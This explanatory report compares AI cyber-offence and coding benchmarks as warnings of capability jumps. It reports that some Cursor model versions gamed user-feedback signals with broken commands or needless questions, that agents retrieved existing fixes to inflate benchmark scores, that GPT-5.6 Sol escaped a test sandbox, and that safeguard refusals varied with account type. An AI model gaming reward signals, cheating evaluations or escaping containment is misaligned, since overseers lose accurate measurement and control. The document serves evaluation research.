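Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, explains how XBOW builds its suite. The company takes open-source applications with known vulnerabilities, freezes them at the vulnerable version and runs its agent on them. The main measure is the miss rate, the share of known vulnerabilities that the agent fails to find. The odds in the last column of the table are the hit rate divided by the miss rate. Ziegler prefers odds for comparing strong models because odds keep growing when the hit rate has little room left to rise.

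| Model in XBOW's agent | Miss rate | Hits per miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 9.0 |

XBOW returned to these figures in its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026), which covers tests from January to July. According to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, the report calls the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 one of the year's clearest leaps in autonomous testing of web applications. But the two models came out more than eight months apart, and Opus 4.6, released in between, had already tripled the odds before GPT-5.5 doubled them. GPT-5.5 was a big advance, but most of the fall from 40% to 10% happened before its release.

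GPT-5 passed 79% of XBOW's benchmark in August 2025, but in the 2026 figures it finds only 60% of the vulnerabilities. Ziegler writes that XBOW runs the same set of applications against every model it has considered, so either something else changed, such as the step limit or the scoring, or the 79% came from a different benchmark. An outsider can't tell which, so joining the two series into one trend line isn't justified.

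XBOW's suite is also approaching saturation, even though it is kept secret. XBOW tests models with and without access to an application's source code. GPT-5.5 did better without the code than GPT-5 did with it. With the code, GPT-5.5 missed so little that Ziegler said the source-code half of the benchmark was no longer useful.

Mythos Preview was the other model that people called a leap that spring. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both had the source code. Each model had 80 actions per task, and only a validated exploit counted. Opus 4.6's miss rate was 18%, which implies a rate of a little over 10% for Mythos Preview, about the same as GPT-5.5's. XBOW's headline measure is therefore consistent with the sceptics' view that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were roughly equal, but both missed so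 few vulnerabilities that it could hardly have shown a large difference.

Other comparisons in the same evaluation point in different directions:

- Per token of output, Mythos Preview closed in on vulnerabilities more precisely than any other model.
- Per dollar, it wasn't the best choice. Anthropic had said that it would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and XBOW could get more accuracy for less money by giving another model more time.
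- On a test of whether a given script is safe to run against a customer's site, its accuracy was 77.8%, below the 81.2% of Opus 4.6. Ziegler found that it tended to follow the letter of the rules where Opus 4.6 had followed their spirit.

Whether Mythos Preview counts as a jump therefore depends on which of XBOW's own measures one picks.

Even a very large rise in a score may be a recovery from an earlier decline rather than a jump in capability. On XBOW's test of whether a model can click the right small button on a web page, Opus 4.6 scored 54.5% and Opus 4.7 scored 98.5%. But recent Opus models had been getting worse at this, and Opus 4.7 mostly reversed the decline. An alarm that compared each model only with its predecessor would have falsely signaled a jump.

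The Mythos evaluation also shows that the public may benefit little from a private tester's early access. Anthropic invited XBOW to test the model about two months before the results came out on May 12. By then the Glasswing companies had had the model for five weeks and Anthropic had been warning officials since March, so XBOW's readers got no lead time.

XBOW also saw progress below the frontier in the first half of 2026. Ziegler told CyberScoop that open-source models had got lost on long, complex tasks half a year earlier, but that models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.5 could now handle them. They were cheap enough that a user could run them for much longer than a frontier model and overtake it. Better models could already do this work, so this isn't a capability jump in the sense used here, and a chart of top scores wouldn't show it. Defenders may care about it just as much,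 since it puts the same abilities within reach of many more attackers.

### Armadin's verdict on public benchmarks

David Slater, co-founder of the red-team company Armadin, told Axios in summer 2026 that the firm had given up on public tests and considered them "useless" by the last quarter of 2025.

That judgement was probably true for Armadin, whose specially trained agents would have exhausted a benchmark well before an ordinary model in a simple scaffold did. It wasn't true of public benchmarks in general for long, since the public benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym clearly showed the jump in spring 2026. Slater described the judgement publicly only half a year or more afterwards, so it couldn't have warned the public in 2025.

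Slater also thinks the tests cover only the fundamentals and are very far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He wants tests of longer attacks in realistic environments that also record how much effort and money an attack takes.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, a consulting firm and large US defence contractor, tried to build something like this with its Cyber Weapon Index. It launched the index on September 2, 2026, together with a product for disrupting AI attackers.

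Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a method in which each model controls an attacking computer and issues commands one at a time, with no menu of tools or other scaffold. Booz Allen gives each model two scores and averages them to produce the index. The vulnerability research score measures whether the model can find flaws in compiled software without the source code, using a small program with a planted flaw and a large, complex software library with a real one. The intrusion score (formally, the Kill Chain Attainment Score) measures how far the model gets through a seven-stage attack on a corporate Windows network, from scouting to full administrative control, both with and without a stolen password. Booz Allen awards points for actions proven by the network's logs, regardless of what the model claims to have done.

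The first edition covered nine American and nine Chinese models, including these six:

| Model | Rank | Vulnerability research | Intrusion | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos | 1 | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 2 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 4 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Four of the 18 models took full control of the network at least once. Only Mythos did so on every attempt when given a password, and it also succeeded without one. Some large differences between models don't show in their average scores. For example, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both average 38, but Muse Spark 1.1 was one of the four that took full control, while Kimi K3 was much better at finding flaws.

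Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet 5, which ranked 15th, an attack harness (a scaffold built for hacking), and reports that the model then rivalled Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* takes this as undermining the league table. It does make the table a worse guide to what attackers can do, since they will use whatever scaffold works. But a bare set-up has an advantage for detecting jumps, because every model gets the same one, so a higher score has to come from the model. XBOW's scores are a better guide to what a finished product can do, but the cause of a higher score is harder to identify.

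Some of the report's results are hard to reconcile. It says that all nine frontier models accessed through their developers' interfaces scored zero on the real flaw, but also that Anthropic's frontier models identified it and that Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web noticed this and suggests that the zero reflects how the test was scored. The report also says that models of every kind scored almost perfectly on the planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability research score of zero. There may be a simple explanation, but readers can't look for it without the tasks and the scoring rules.

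The index's first edition confirmed a jump that was already well known, as Mythos Preview had been in the news since April. It didn't include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI had announced the day before that the model had reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. Booz Allen added Astra within about a week. Sanabria (2026), who writes for security practitioners, reads the new charts in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* as giving Astra full marks on the intrusion test, like Mythos. Sanabria also objects that the index leaves out costs. Sanabria assumes that nobody was actively defending the network. Booz Allen calls the network "defended" and mentions intrusion sensors, but these may have recorded attacks without stopping them.

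Repeating the index makes it more useful as a warning. Booz Allen's October 28 update (2026) covered 30 models and ranked Claude Opus 5 first, after it took full control of the network on every attempt, with and without a password. The most interesting change was the arrival in seventh place of GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers without a provider watching. It raised the highest Chinese intrusion score from 47 to 70, compared with the best American score of 86.

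Booz Allen also predicted in September that within six months most models would be able to complete the whole attack. By late October it counted three that could.

### BB Arena

BB Arena is a leaderboard that ranks AI models on hacking websites and APIs. Its *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), updated on November 25, covers 31 configurations, each one model at one effort level. Every model works in the same neutral harness on 100 private practice targets, without source code or hints. Each target has four stages, from the first break to the completed attack, and counts as solved only if the model proves all four. A model that fails gets one retry.

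The labs are hard. Claude Opus 5 solved the most, with 22, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each and Grok 4.7 with 18. At these levels the standard error of the difference between two models is five to six labs, so the order of the top four could easily be luck. A better model would still have plenty of room to stand out, which XBOW's suite now has trouble providing.

Counting rungs also helps with very hard tests, on which a model can improve and still score zero. Mistral Large 4.0 solved only three labs but proved 80 of the 400 rungs. If its successor also solved three labs but proved 130 rungs, the rung count would show the improvement.

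BB Arena also publishes costs, which Booz Allen's index does not. Running all the labs cost $33 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $923 with Claude Opus 5, and the results were almost the same. This fits what XBOW saw in cheaper models a few months earlier.

GPT-6 Sol solved five labs, down from 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it may have stopped early rather than lacked the skill. It spent an average of 5.9 minutes on each lab, compared with 10.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol and more than 24 for Claude Opus 5, and used less than half as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol. Similarly, Opus 4.7 looked weak at XBOW until Ziegler counted its work differently.

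### Where the suites disagree, and refusals

Booz Allen and BB Arena both put Claude Opus 5 first, and below that their rankings diverge.

| Model | Cyber Weapon Index | BB Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1st (October) | 1st |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3rd (September) | 6th |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7th (October) | 13th |
| Grok 4.7 | Refused attack tasks (October) | 4th, no refusals |

Some of this is unsurprising, because the two leaderboards cover different sets of models and their ranks aren't exactly comparable. In BB Arena, a model can also move several places by solving two more labs. The leaderboards test different skills too. Taking over a Windows network has little in common with breaking into a website, and half of Booz Allen's index comes from analysing compiled software, which BB Arena doesn't test. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* describes a different mix, with 257 challenges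 that include attacks on cloud services.

A suite can also show no difference between models because they are about equally good at the skill it tests. HackerOne had GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 judge whether reported vulnerabilities were exploitable. All three did very well, and the best and worst differed by only one verdict out of 38. XBOW found large gaps between models, but in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rather than checking them. A company that only needed a model to sort incoming reports would have been right to conclude that, for its purposes, there was no jump in spring 2026.

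With Grok 4.7, however, the developer's safeguards interfered with Booz Allen's measurement. Booz Allen says the model refused attack tasks where the firm lacked a privileged account with the provider or the provider didn't offer one. Yet the model worked through all of BB Arena's labs without refusing. BB Arena's testers may have had a different kind of account, since the site labels models it reaches through "verified cyber access". Or the model may treat a practice website as harmless and the takeover of a company network as an attack. Booz Allen had already seen refusals vary with the circumstances. When it gave two OpenAI models the same task, which required stealth, the general model refused and a version tuned for security work carried it out.

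The two leaderboards also handle refusals differently. BB Arena drops a configuration from the ranking if refusals stop it in more than 10 of the 100 labs, and has excluded 11 of the 31 configurations for this reason. Booz Allen keeps such models in the index and marks them with an asterisk, since they may still help with finding vulnerabilities. A model that scored 80 for vulnerability research and zero for intrusion because it refused would get an index of 40, about the same as a mediocre model that tried everything. BB Arena's rule avoids such misleading scores but leaves readers without a score for the excluded configurations.

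Refusals are a serious problem for early warning, because the models most likely to show a jump in capability also tend to have the strictest safeguards. Booz Allen found that every leading American provider it tested now restricts autonomous attacks in some way. GPT-6 Astra, which beat AISI's hardest cyber range with its safeguards switched off, isn't among the 20 models that BB Arena ranks. A security company that tests new models through an ordinary customer account will increasingly measure the safeguards, and it will need the developer's permission to measure the capabilities behind them.

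## Coding companies' own test suites

Safeguards interfere with coding tests, though much less than with hacking tests. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 has strict safeguards and is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is available only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), safeguards stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark of tasks done by typing commands, and passed the work to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 88.0%. Differences in tasks, scaffolds and settings often change a coding score by much more than this 3.7-point gap.

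### How CursorBench works

Cursor, whose code editor has a built-in AI agent, tests models on a private suite called CursorBench. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the tasks come from real sessions in which the company's engineers asked an agent for help. Anthropic says some also come from outside traffic. Each task has a codebase, the engineer's request and a reference set of changes.

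The requests are vague and short, with a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on public benchmarks. But the median reference solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two versions of SWE-bench, the best-known public collection of programming tasks. In one CursorBench task, an engineer complains that a job reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded, and points the agent to a file and some server logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a build tool that rewrites the code so that the code never clears an old error.

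Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor's evaluator Nate Schmidt, describes two more tasks. One gives the model an error trace and the single word "fix". The other tests whether the model challenges a user who blames the wrong part of the program.

Cursor runs every model through the whole set several times, in the agent software its customers use, and averages the results. A vague request has many acceptable answers, so grading is harder than on SWE-bench, where a solution passes if the project's tests pass. Cursor therefore also measures code quality, efficiency and how the agent behaves towards the user. Smaller companion suites check, for example, whether a model leaves the code alone when the user only asked a question.

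### Checking the scores against users

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, write that even the best benchmarks only approximate real use, so Cursor also runs live experiments that compare results from users given different versions of its scaffold. One measure is the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's changes that are still in the user's codebase after a fixed time. Another uses a language model to judge from the user's next message whether they were satisfied. They probably were if they moved on to the next feature, but probably not if they pasted in an error message.

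Schmidt studies what makes developers quietly switch models in the middle of a task. The new model has to process the whole conversation again, which makes its first reply slower and more expensive. A switch is therefore probably better evidence than a complaint, although people also switch to save money.

With enough traffic, these measures can detect small changes. After Cursor retrained its Composer 1.5 model on users' reactions, edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, according to daily.dev. A capability jump should produce a bigger shift, possibly within days. However, some versions of the model in the same project learned to game the signals, avoiding bad marks by issuing broken commands or asking unnecessary questions.

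User signals have two weaknesses as warnings of jumps in capability. First, Heule and Katz describe experiments that compare scaffolds, and comparing models would be harder because users choose which model to use. If they save their hardest problems for the best model, they may rewrite more of its code than of a weaker model's. Second, users can't react to a model before they have it, so their behaviour can't give a warning earlier than a launch-day score. Cursor's staff are an exception, since they try some models for weeks before launch.

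### Which models CursorBench separates

Cursor built the suite because public scores had stopped matching what developers thought of the models. Its standard example is a pair of models on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 73.3% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. The March report compares CursorBench with two other public benchmarks, and six of its models show the pattern:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
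| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 68.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.1% |
| GLM-5 | 42.7% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |

The best and worst of these are 28 points apart on CursorBench, 19 on Terminal-Bench and 12 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The difference between benchmarks is clearest for GLM-5, a Chinese model that was within 1.5 points of GPT-5.2 on both public benchmarks but almost 14 points behind on CursorBench. GLM-5 may have trained on material closer to the public tasks, cope badly with vague requests, or fit Cursor's scaffold less well, but it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

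CursorBench doesn't always separate models better than public benchmarks do. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 10.6 points on the public SWE-Bench Pro, in the developers' own figures, but by only 3.9 points on the July version of CursorBench. Cursor also scores its own models on the suite. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent tests but first on Cursor's, with all models at default settings.

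Most models have several effort levels, which control how long they work on a problem and can greatly change their scores. In Cursor's latest table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 23.0% at low effort and 40.9% at maximum. A company that compared an old model at low effort with a new one at maximum effort could report a jump even if the two were equally capable. Epoch AI lists each effort level separately when it copies the leaderboard.

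The scaffold can have an equally large effect. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran GPT-5.4 nano on the benchmark in two scaffolds. The model scored 37.4% in a plain command-line scaffold and 52.1% in OpenAI's own Codex.

### New tasks and broken trend lines

Cursor replaces or adds tasks as models improve, which keeps the suite from saturating. It went through five versions in 2026:

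| Version | Main change | Top score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 (March) | Editing, restructuring and fixing code | GPT-5.4, 63.9% |
| 3.1 (June) | Understanding code, finding bugs, planning, review | Fable 5, 72.9% |
| 3.2 (July) | Following instructions, advanced tool use | Fable 5, 70.5% |
| 4.0 (by September 10) | Long projects | Fable 5.1, 51.8% |
| 4.1 (by December 1) | Changed instruction tasks, longer time limit | Gemini 4 Neon, 65.4% |

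The top scores are those published at about the date given. They fell sharply in September and were still below their June level in December because the tasks had become harder, not because coding models had become worse. For example, Cursor's *Claude Fable 5.1* reported a score of 73.4% for that model on version 3.2, while LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), an independent tracker, recorded 51.8% for it on version 4.0 on September 10.

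If a company reruns old models on its new tasks, analysts may still be able to follow the trend after a version change. Several models appear in both Cursor's July table and its table for version 4.0. Opus 5 fell from 70.0% to 46.6%, and Composer 2.5 from 56.1% to 27.7%. In the Rasch model, the new tasks are harder by a similar amount, 0.94 to 1.20 units, for Composer 2.5 and the six models with maximum-effort scores on both versions. An analyst could therefore join the two series by subtracting about one unit from the older results, with an uncertainty of 0.1 to 0.2 units.

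A capability jump of a full unit would still be visible after such a correction, but ordinary progress might not be. For example, Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 3.4 points on version 3.2, or only about 0.17 units.

The link between versions becomes weaker as old models drop out of the tables. Fable 5, the leader in June and July, is missing from the version 4.0 table, and GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model in both the July and December tables. It was 3.3 points behind the leader in July and 24.5 points behind in December. The wider gap strongly suggests that December's leader was much more capable than July's, but this comparison depends on one model, which could have done unusually well or badly on either set of tasks.

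The prompts, scaffolding and time limit change as well as the tasks. Cursor attributes part of Fable 5.2's score to improved prompts and scaffolding, according to LLMReference's account of the model's system card. Between versions 4.0 and 4.1 of the suite, the model's score rose by 1.3 points, while its average cost per task rose from $32.79 to $48.11 and its token use rose by about half. The longer time limit probably explains much of the increase in cost and token use.

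Public benchmarks face the same problem. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show users what they have to redo. A change to the tasks, prompts or computing resources means running all the models again, a change to the grading means regrading old answers, and a change to the documentation requires neither. A company could adopt the same rule for its private suite without revealing any tasks. The rule would be most useful when a new version of the suite comes out just as a much better model arrives, because a chart without reruns would then mix the two effects.

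### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a private suite to test whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for it and spent over 40 hours on each task.

The maintainers mark some requirements as blockers, meaning that they would reject any code that failed them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the rest. Besides the usual tests, the grading includes some less common checks:

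- The tests that the model writes must fail on the original, faulty code, since otherwise they don't detect the fault.
- The changes must stay within set limits on size and on which files they touch.
- A language model adjusts the graders' tests to the names the solution uses, so that a valid solution doesn't fail for calling a function something else.

Task authors also test their own grading, first with a bad solution written to cheat it and then with an unusual but valid one that should pass.

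One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, so an ordinary test of the output would have passed. The solution still failed, because if anyone later changed where the function sends its text, the first line would be separated from the rest.

The first results were published on June 8. Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, known as the Diamond set, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. A day later, Anthropic reported 29.3% for Fable 5.

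The share of Diamond tasks that passed all blockers roughly doubled, from 14.5% to 30.2%, but with only 50 tasks, that rise is about 1.9 standard errors by the formula used earlier. On SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, the rise from 69.2% to 80% is about 4.8 standard errors. Both standard-error figures are rough, since the models took the same tasks several times. Still, the public benchmark's tasks are easier, but it has enough of them to give stronger evidence of improvement.

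### What secret tasks reveal about contamination

Cognition doesn't plan to publish its tasks, because models could then learn them. But the tasks are based on public software, which models may well have trained on. Cursor's engineers work on a codebase that outsiders can't download, and in March the company wrote that CursorBench completely avoided contamination.

By July that was no longer true. On its results page for version 3.2, Cursor warns that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data of xAI's Grok 4.5. Cursor could not tell how much this had helped and said the data would be left out of future models. Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% on CursorBench, half a point below GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a new public benchmark, it scored 17.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%. The tests measure different skills, so the whole discrepancy can't be attributed to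 the leak, but an analyst who knew only the CursorBench score could easily have overrated Grok 4.5.

SWE-Bench Pro could measure contamination more directly because Scale AI divided it into a public set, a secret held-out set, and a commercial set taken from companies' private code. If the first two sets are equally hard, comparing them would work like the experiment described earlier, with half the tasks public and half secret. A low score on the commercial set is harder to interpret because private business code may be more difficult or less familiar.

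On the public set, models can also look up the answers during the test. CAIS found that agents could search a project's saved history, or the internet, for the fix that programmers had made. In June 2026 Cursor measured the effect, according to DoNews' *Cursor研究发现编程AI在基准测试中频繁“作弊”*, a brief on a Chinese news site. Opus 4.8 retrieved existing fixes for 63% of the problems it solved. When Cursor blocked access to the internet and the project history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

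This distorts the signal in the same way as contamination, but differs from it because the answers needn't have been in the training data. Opus 4.8 lost 14 points, more than the 11 points by which Fable 5 beat it in Anthropic's figures. A new model that was only better at searching could therefore appear to be a much better programmer. Keeping the tasks secret prevents this, as does cutting off the agent's access in a public benchmark.

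Tests on companies' private code are still small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on codebases licensed from real businesses. Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 38.8%, but the benchmark has only ten tasks. Its 640 total runs across eight configurations reduce the effect of luck in each attempt, but they can't show how a model would do on other tasks.

Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends that companies start with five to ten tasks of their own. That may be enough to choose a model, but not to detect a jump in capability, because even on ten well-matched tasks, a gain of one Rasch unit is only 1.1 standard errors.

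### Did a coding suite give the first warning?

No dated case shows a coding company's test suite publicly revealing a jump in capability before a public benchmark did, though the private suites often showed finer differences between models than public benchmarks did.

The best-documented case is the release of Fable 5 in June 2026:

| Test | Tasks | Earlier Claude model | Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
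| SWE-Bench Pro | Public | Opus 4.8, 69.2% | 80% |
| FrontierCode Diamond | Secret | Opus 4.8, 13.4% | 29.3% |
| CursorBench 3.1 | Secret | Opus 4.7, 64.8% | 72.9% |
| APEX-SWE | Mercor's own | Opus 4.8, 45.3% | 65.5% |

Anthropic published the first three Fable 5 scores together on launch day. The fourth comes from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-written data and tests, called the result the largest jump it had recorded between consecutive frontier releases. Mercor tested the model before the launch but published the score in launch week, so the test gave the public no earlier warning.

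The score Cursor measured was so high that Schmidt's team suspected cheating. They read the model's reasoning on the hardest tasks and found real solutions that other models had missed, which is a useful check before raising an alarm. If Cursor or Mercor had been free to call a government at that point, officials might have heard about the result before the launch. But anyone with the same early access could have run SWE-Bench Pro. Mythos Preview, which some companies had been using since April, scored 77.8% on it, so most of the rise in the table was already measurable on public tasks two months before Fable 5 came out.

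It is also unclear whether Fable 5 was a capability jump in the sense used here. Mercor compared it with the previous releases, not with a trend. Anthropic judged the model's capabilities to be on the expected trendline when it assessed the model's ability to automate AI research.

A private suite can also fail to show a model's strength at first. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks and then repeated the test in Cursor's scaffold. The second run, published on June 17, produced very different results, including the best security score the company had recorded.

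An earlier jump may have come in the winter of 2025 to 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as calling Fable 5 the biggest step he had felt since Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A few weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, Cherny realised that he was doing all his coding through the agent and uninstalled his code editor.

Public scores showed little sign of a jump that winter. SWE-bench Verified showed only the slow, partly contaminated rise described earlier. If Cherny's experience was typical, users noticed a change that did not show up in this benchmark. But he works for the company that made the model, and he was looking back seven months later.

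CursorBench doesn't settle whether Opus 4.5 was a jump in capability. The model scored 48.4% in the March 2026 report, about four months after its release, and was eight points behind GPT-5.2, another model from that winter. To find out, Cursor would have to run earlier models on the same tasks. Its records of which models users kept or abandoned could also show whether developers' behaviour changed in November, before the March scores appeared.

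## Red-team firms and government institutes that test before release

Product companies such as Cursor and XBOW sometimes get early access to a model. Irregular gets it routinely, because developers hire the firm to test models before release. It found that GPT-5 was not yet dependable as an offensive tool.

### How a hired tester works

A red-team firm's work starts with a contract. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists the legal documents that can protect a developer's secrets: a non-disclosure agreement, an engagement letter, and rules on what the tester may do. A developer can also borrow controls from auditing in other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically. Irregular doesn't appear to have published its contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether it is allowed to warn a government directly when it finds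 something alarming.

The developer then gives the tester one of three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model's internals and the ability to retrain it. For hacking tests, the developer also has to switch off the usual safeguards.

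The same paper suggests giving outside testers black-box access for minor updates and deeper access for releases with significant capability jumps. This is circular for early warning, because the developer has to suspect a jump before the testers get the best tools for measuring one.

Finally, the tester reports to the developer, which can include the results in its system card. Readers may not learn much from what becomes public. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Irregular posted a summary, *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular reported that the model solved all of its short tasks, and more of its long scenarios than GPT-5.4 did, at a lower cost per success. The summary gave no scores for the scenarios, so readers could tell that GPT-5.5 was better but not whether it was above the trend.

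Results from different developers can also be hard to compare. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro includes a score on a "v2" third-party cyber benchmark, which Epoch AI identifies as Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI had to ask Irregular whether the developers' scores were comparable, and Irregular confirmed that they were.

### CyScenarioBench

Irregular built CyScenarioBench because leading models had mostly saturated its earlier tasks, even those it rated hard. When the firm announced the new suite in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, no model it had tested could solve any of it.

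To write a scenario, Irregular studies a real attack and works out what the attackers had to decide and what obstacles they faced. It turns this into an attack tree, a branching diagram of possible routes with the requirements for each step, and then builds a new network with a similar structure. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes some scenarios with simulated employees who may be deceived or grow suspicious, and others with a password hidden in a meeting recording. The firm can test a model on a single step, one branch of the tree or a whole campaign, and it keeps all the scenarios private.

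A small gain in a model's reliability can sharply raise its success rate on long scenarios. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds in 74%. The increase still matters to defenders, who care about whether the whole attack succeeds.

| Model | Average success | Who published it |
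| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | Google |
| Muse Spark | 0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | Irregular |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | Irregular |

The first five rows aren't in order of release, though they look like a steady climb. Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview and is the weaker model. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular mentions that three older models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the suite than GLM-5.2, which solved nothing, so they had scored above zero. Without their scores, an outsider can't draw the trend line needed to decide whether 29.2% was a jump.

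Epoch AI took all three Claude scores from Anthropic's June 9 launch post for Mythos 5. By then Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for two months. Irregular may have known the result much earlier, but the public got no lead time from this source.

The suite is also small. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 11 scenarios and solved seven at least once. The gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 amounts to less than one scenario. The later comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra used ten scenarios, and the rise between them is only about 1.5 standard errors by the formula used earlier. That figure is probably too low, because both models took the same scenarios several times, but CyScenarioBench alone would still be a weak basis for an alarm.

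### FrontierCyber

In June 2026 Irregular introduced a much larger suite, FrontierCyber, in which models attack real phones, routers, databases and other software with their normal defences in place. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, every run of a challenge has the same starting configuration, tools, budget and goal, so that the results of such open-ended attacks can be compared. In one challenge the model can only send a text message to a phone and must gain control that survives a restart, with a hidden string serving as proof of success.

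Irregular also looks for partial progress. It may install an app with a unique name on a phone and then give the model access only through the browser, which offers no legitimate way to see what else is installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably gotten past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches its goal.

Irregular has to predict how difficult each challenge is, since nobody knows in advance how it can be solved. It sorts the challenges into four bands, from Easy to Elite, based on how complex the system is, how closely researchers have already examined it and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then checks these predictions against the models' results.

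Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which gives the first detailed results, reports that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges. It also found zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in a widely used database and in current phones. Irregular had also tested GPT-5.5, which had already found the most severe of these flaws, and the firm rated GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger. The first results from a new kind of test nearly always look dramatic, and running the previous model as well is the simplest protection against a false alarm.

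Success on FrontierCyber doesn't always require finding a flaw from scratch. In another successful attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol had to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for running code. It found that the sandbox's developers had merged a fix into their public code 55 minutes before the test began, guessed that the fix closed a security hole, and attacked the installed version, which still had the hole. The model escaped five hours after the merge, and users got the fixed version four days later.

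The suite did show a clear jump with the next model. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is about 5.7 standard errors, far too large to be luck.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The bands seem to be a poor guide to real difficulty, at least below Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and both models did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular warns against reading much into any single prediction. But the overall jump doesn't depend on the bands, because both models faced the same challenges.

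On identical challenges, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was about two and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Comparing Astra's 86 of 226 with the earlier 19 of 197 would make it look four times as high. Sol's rate went from 10% to 15% between the two reports without any announced change to the model. Irregular adds challenges, and existing ones can get easier as flaws and techniques become public, so the firm accepts comparisons only between models tested at the same time on the same version of the suite.

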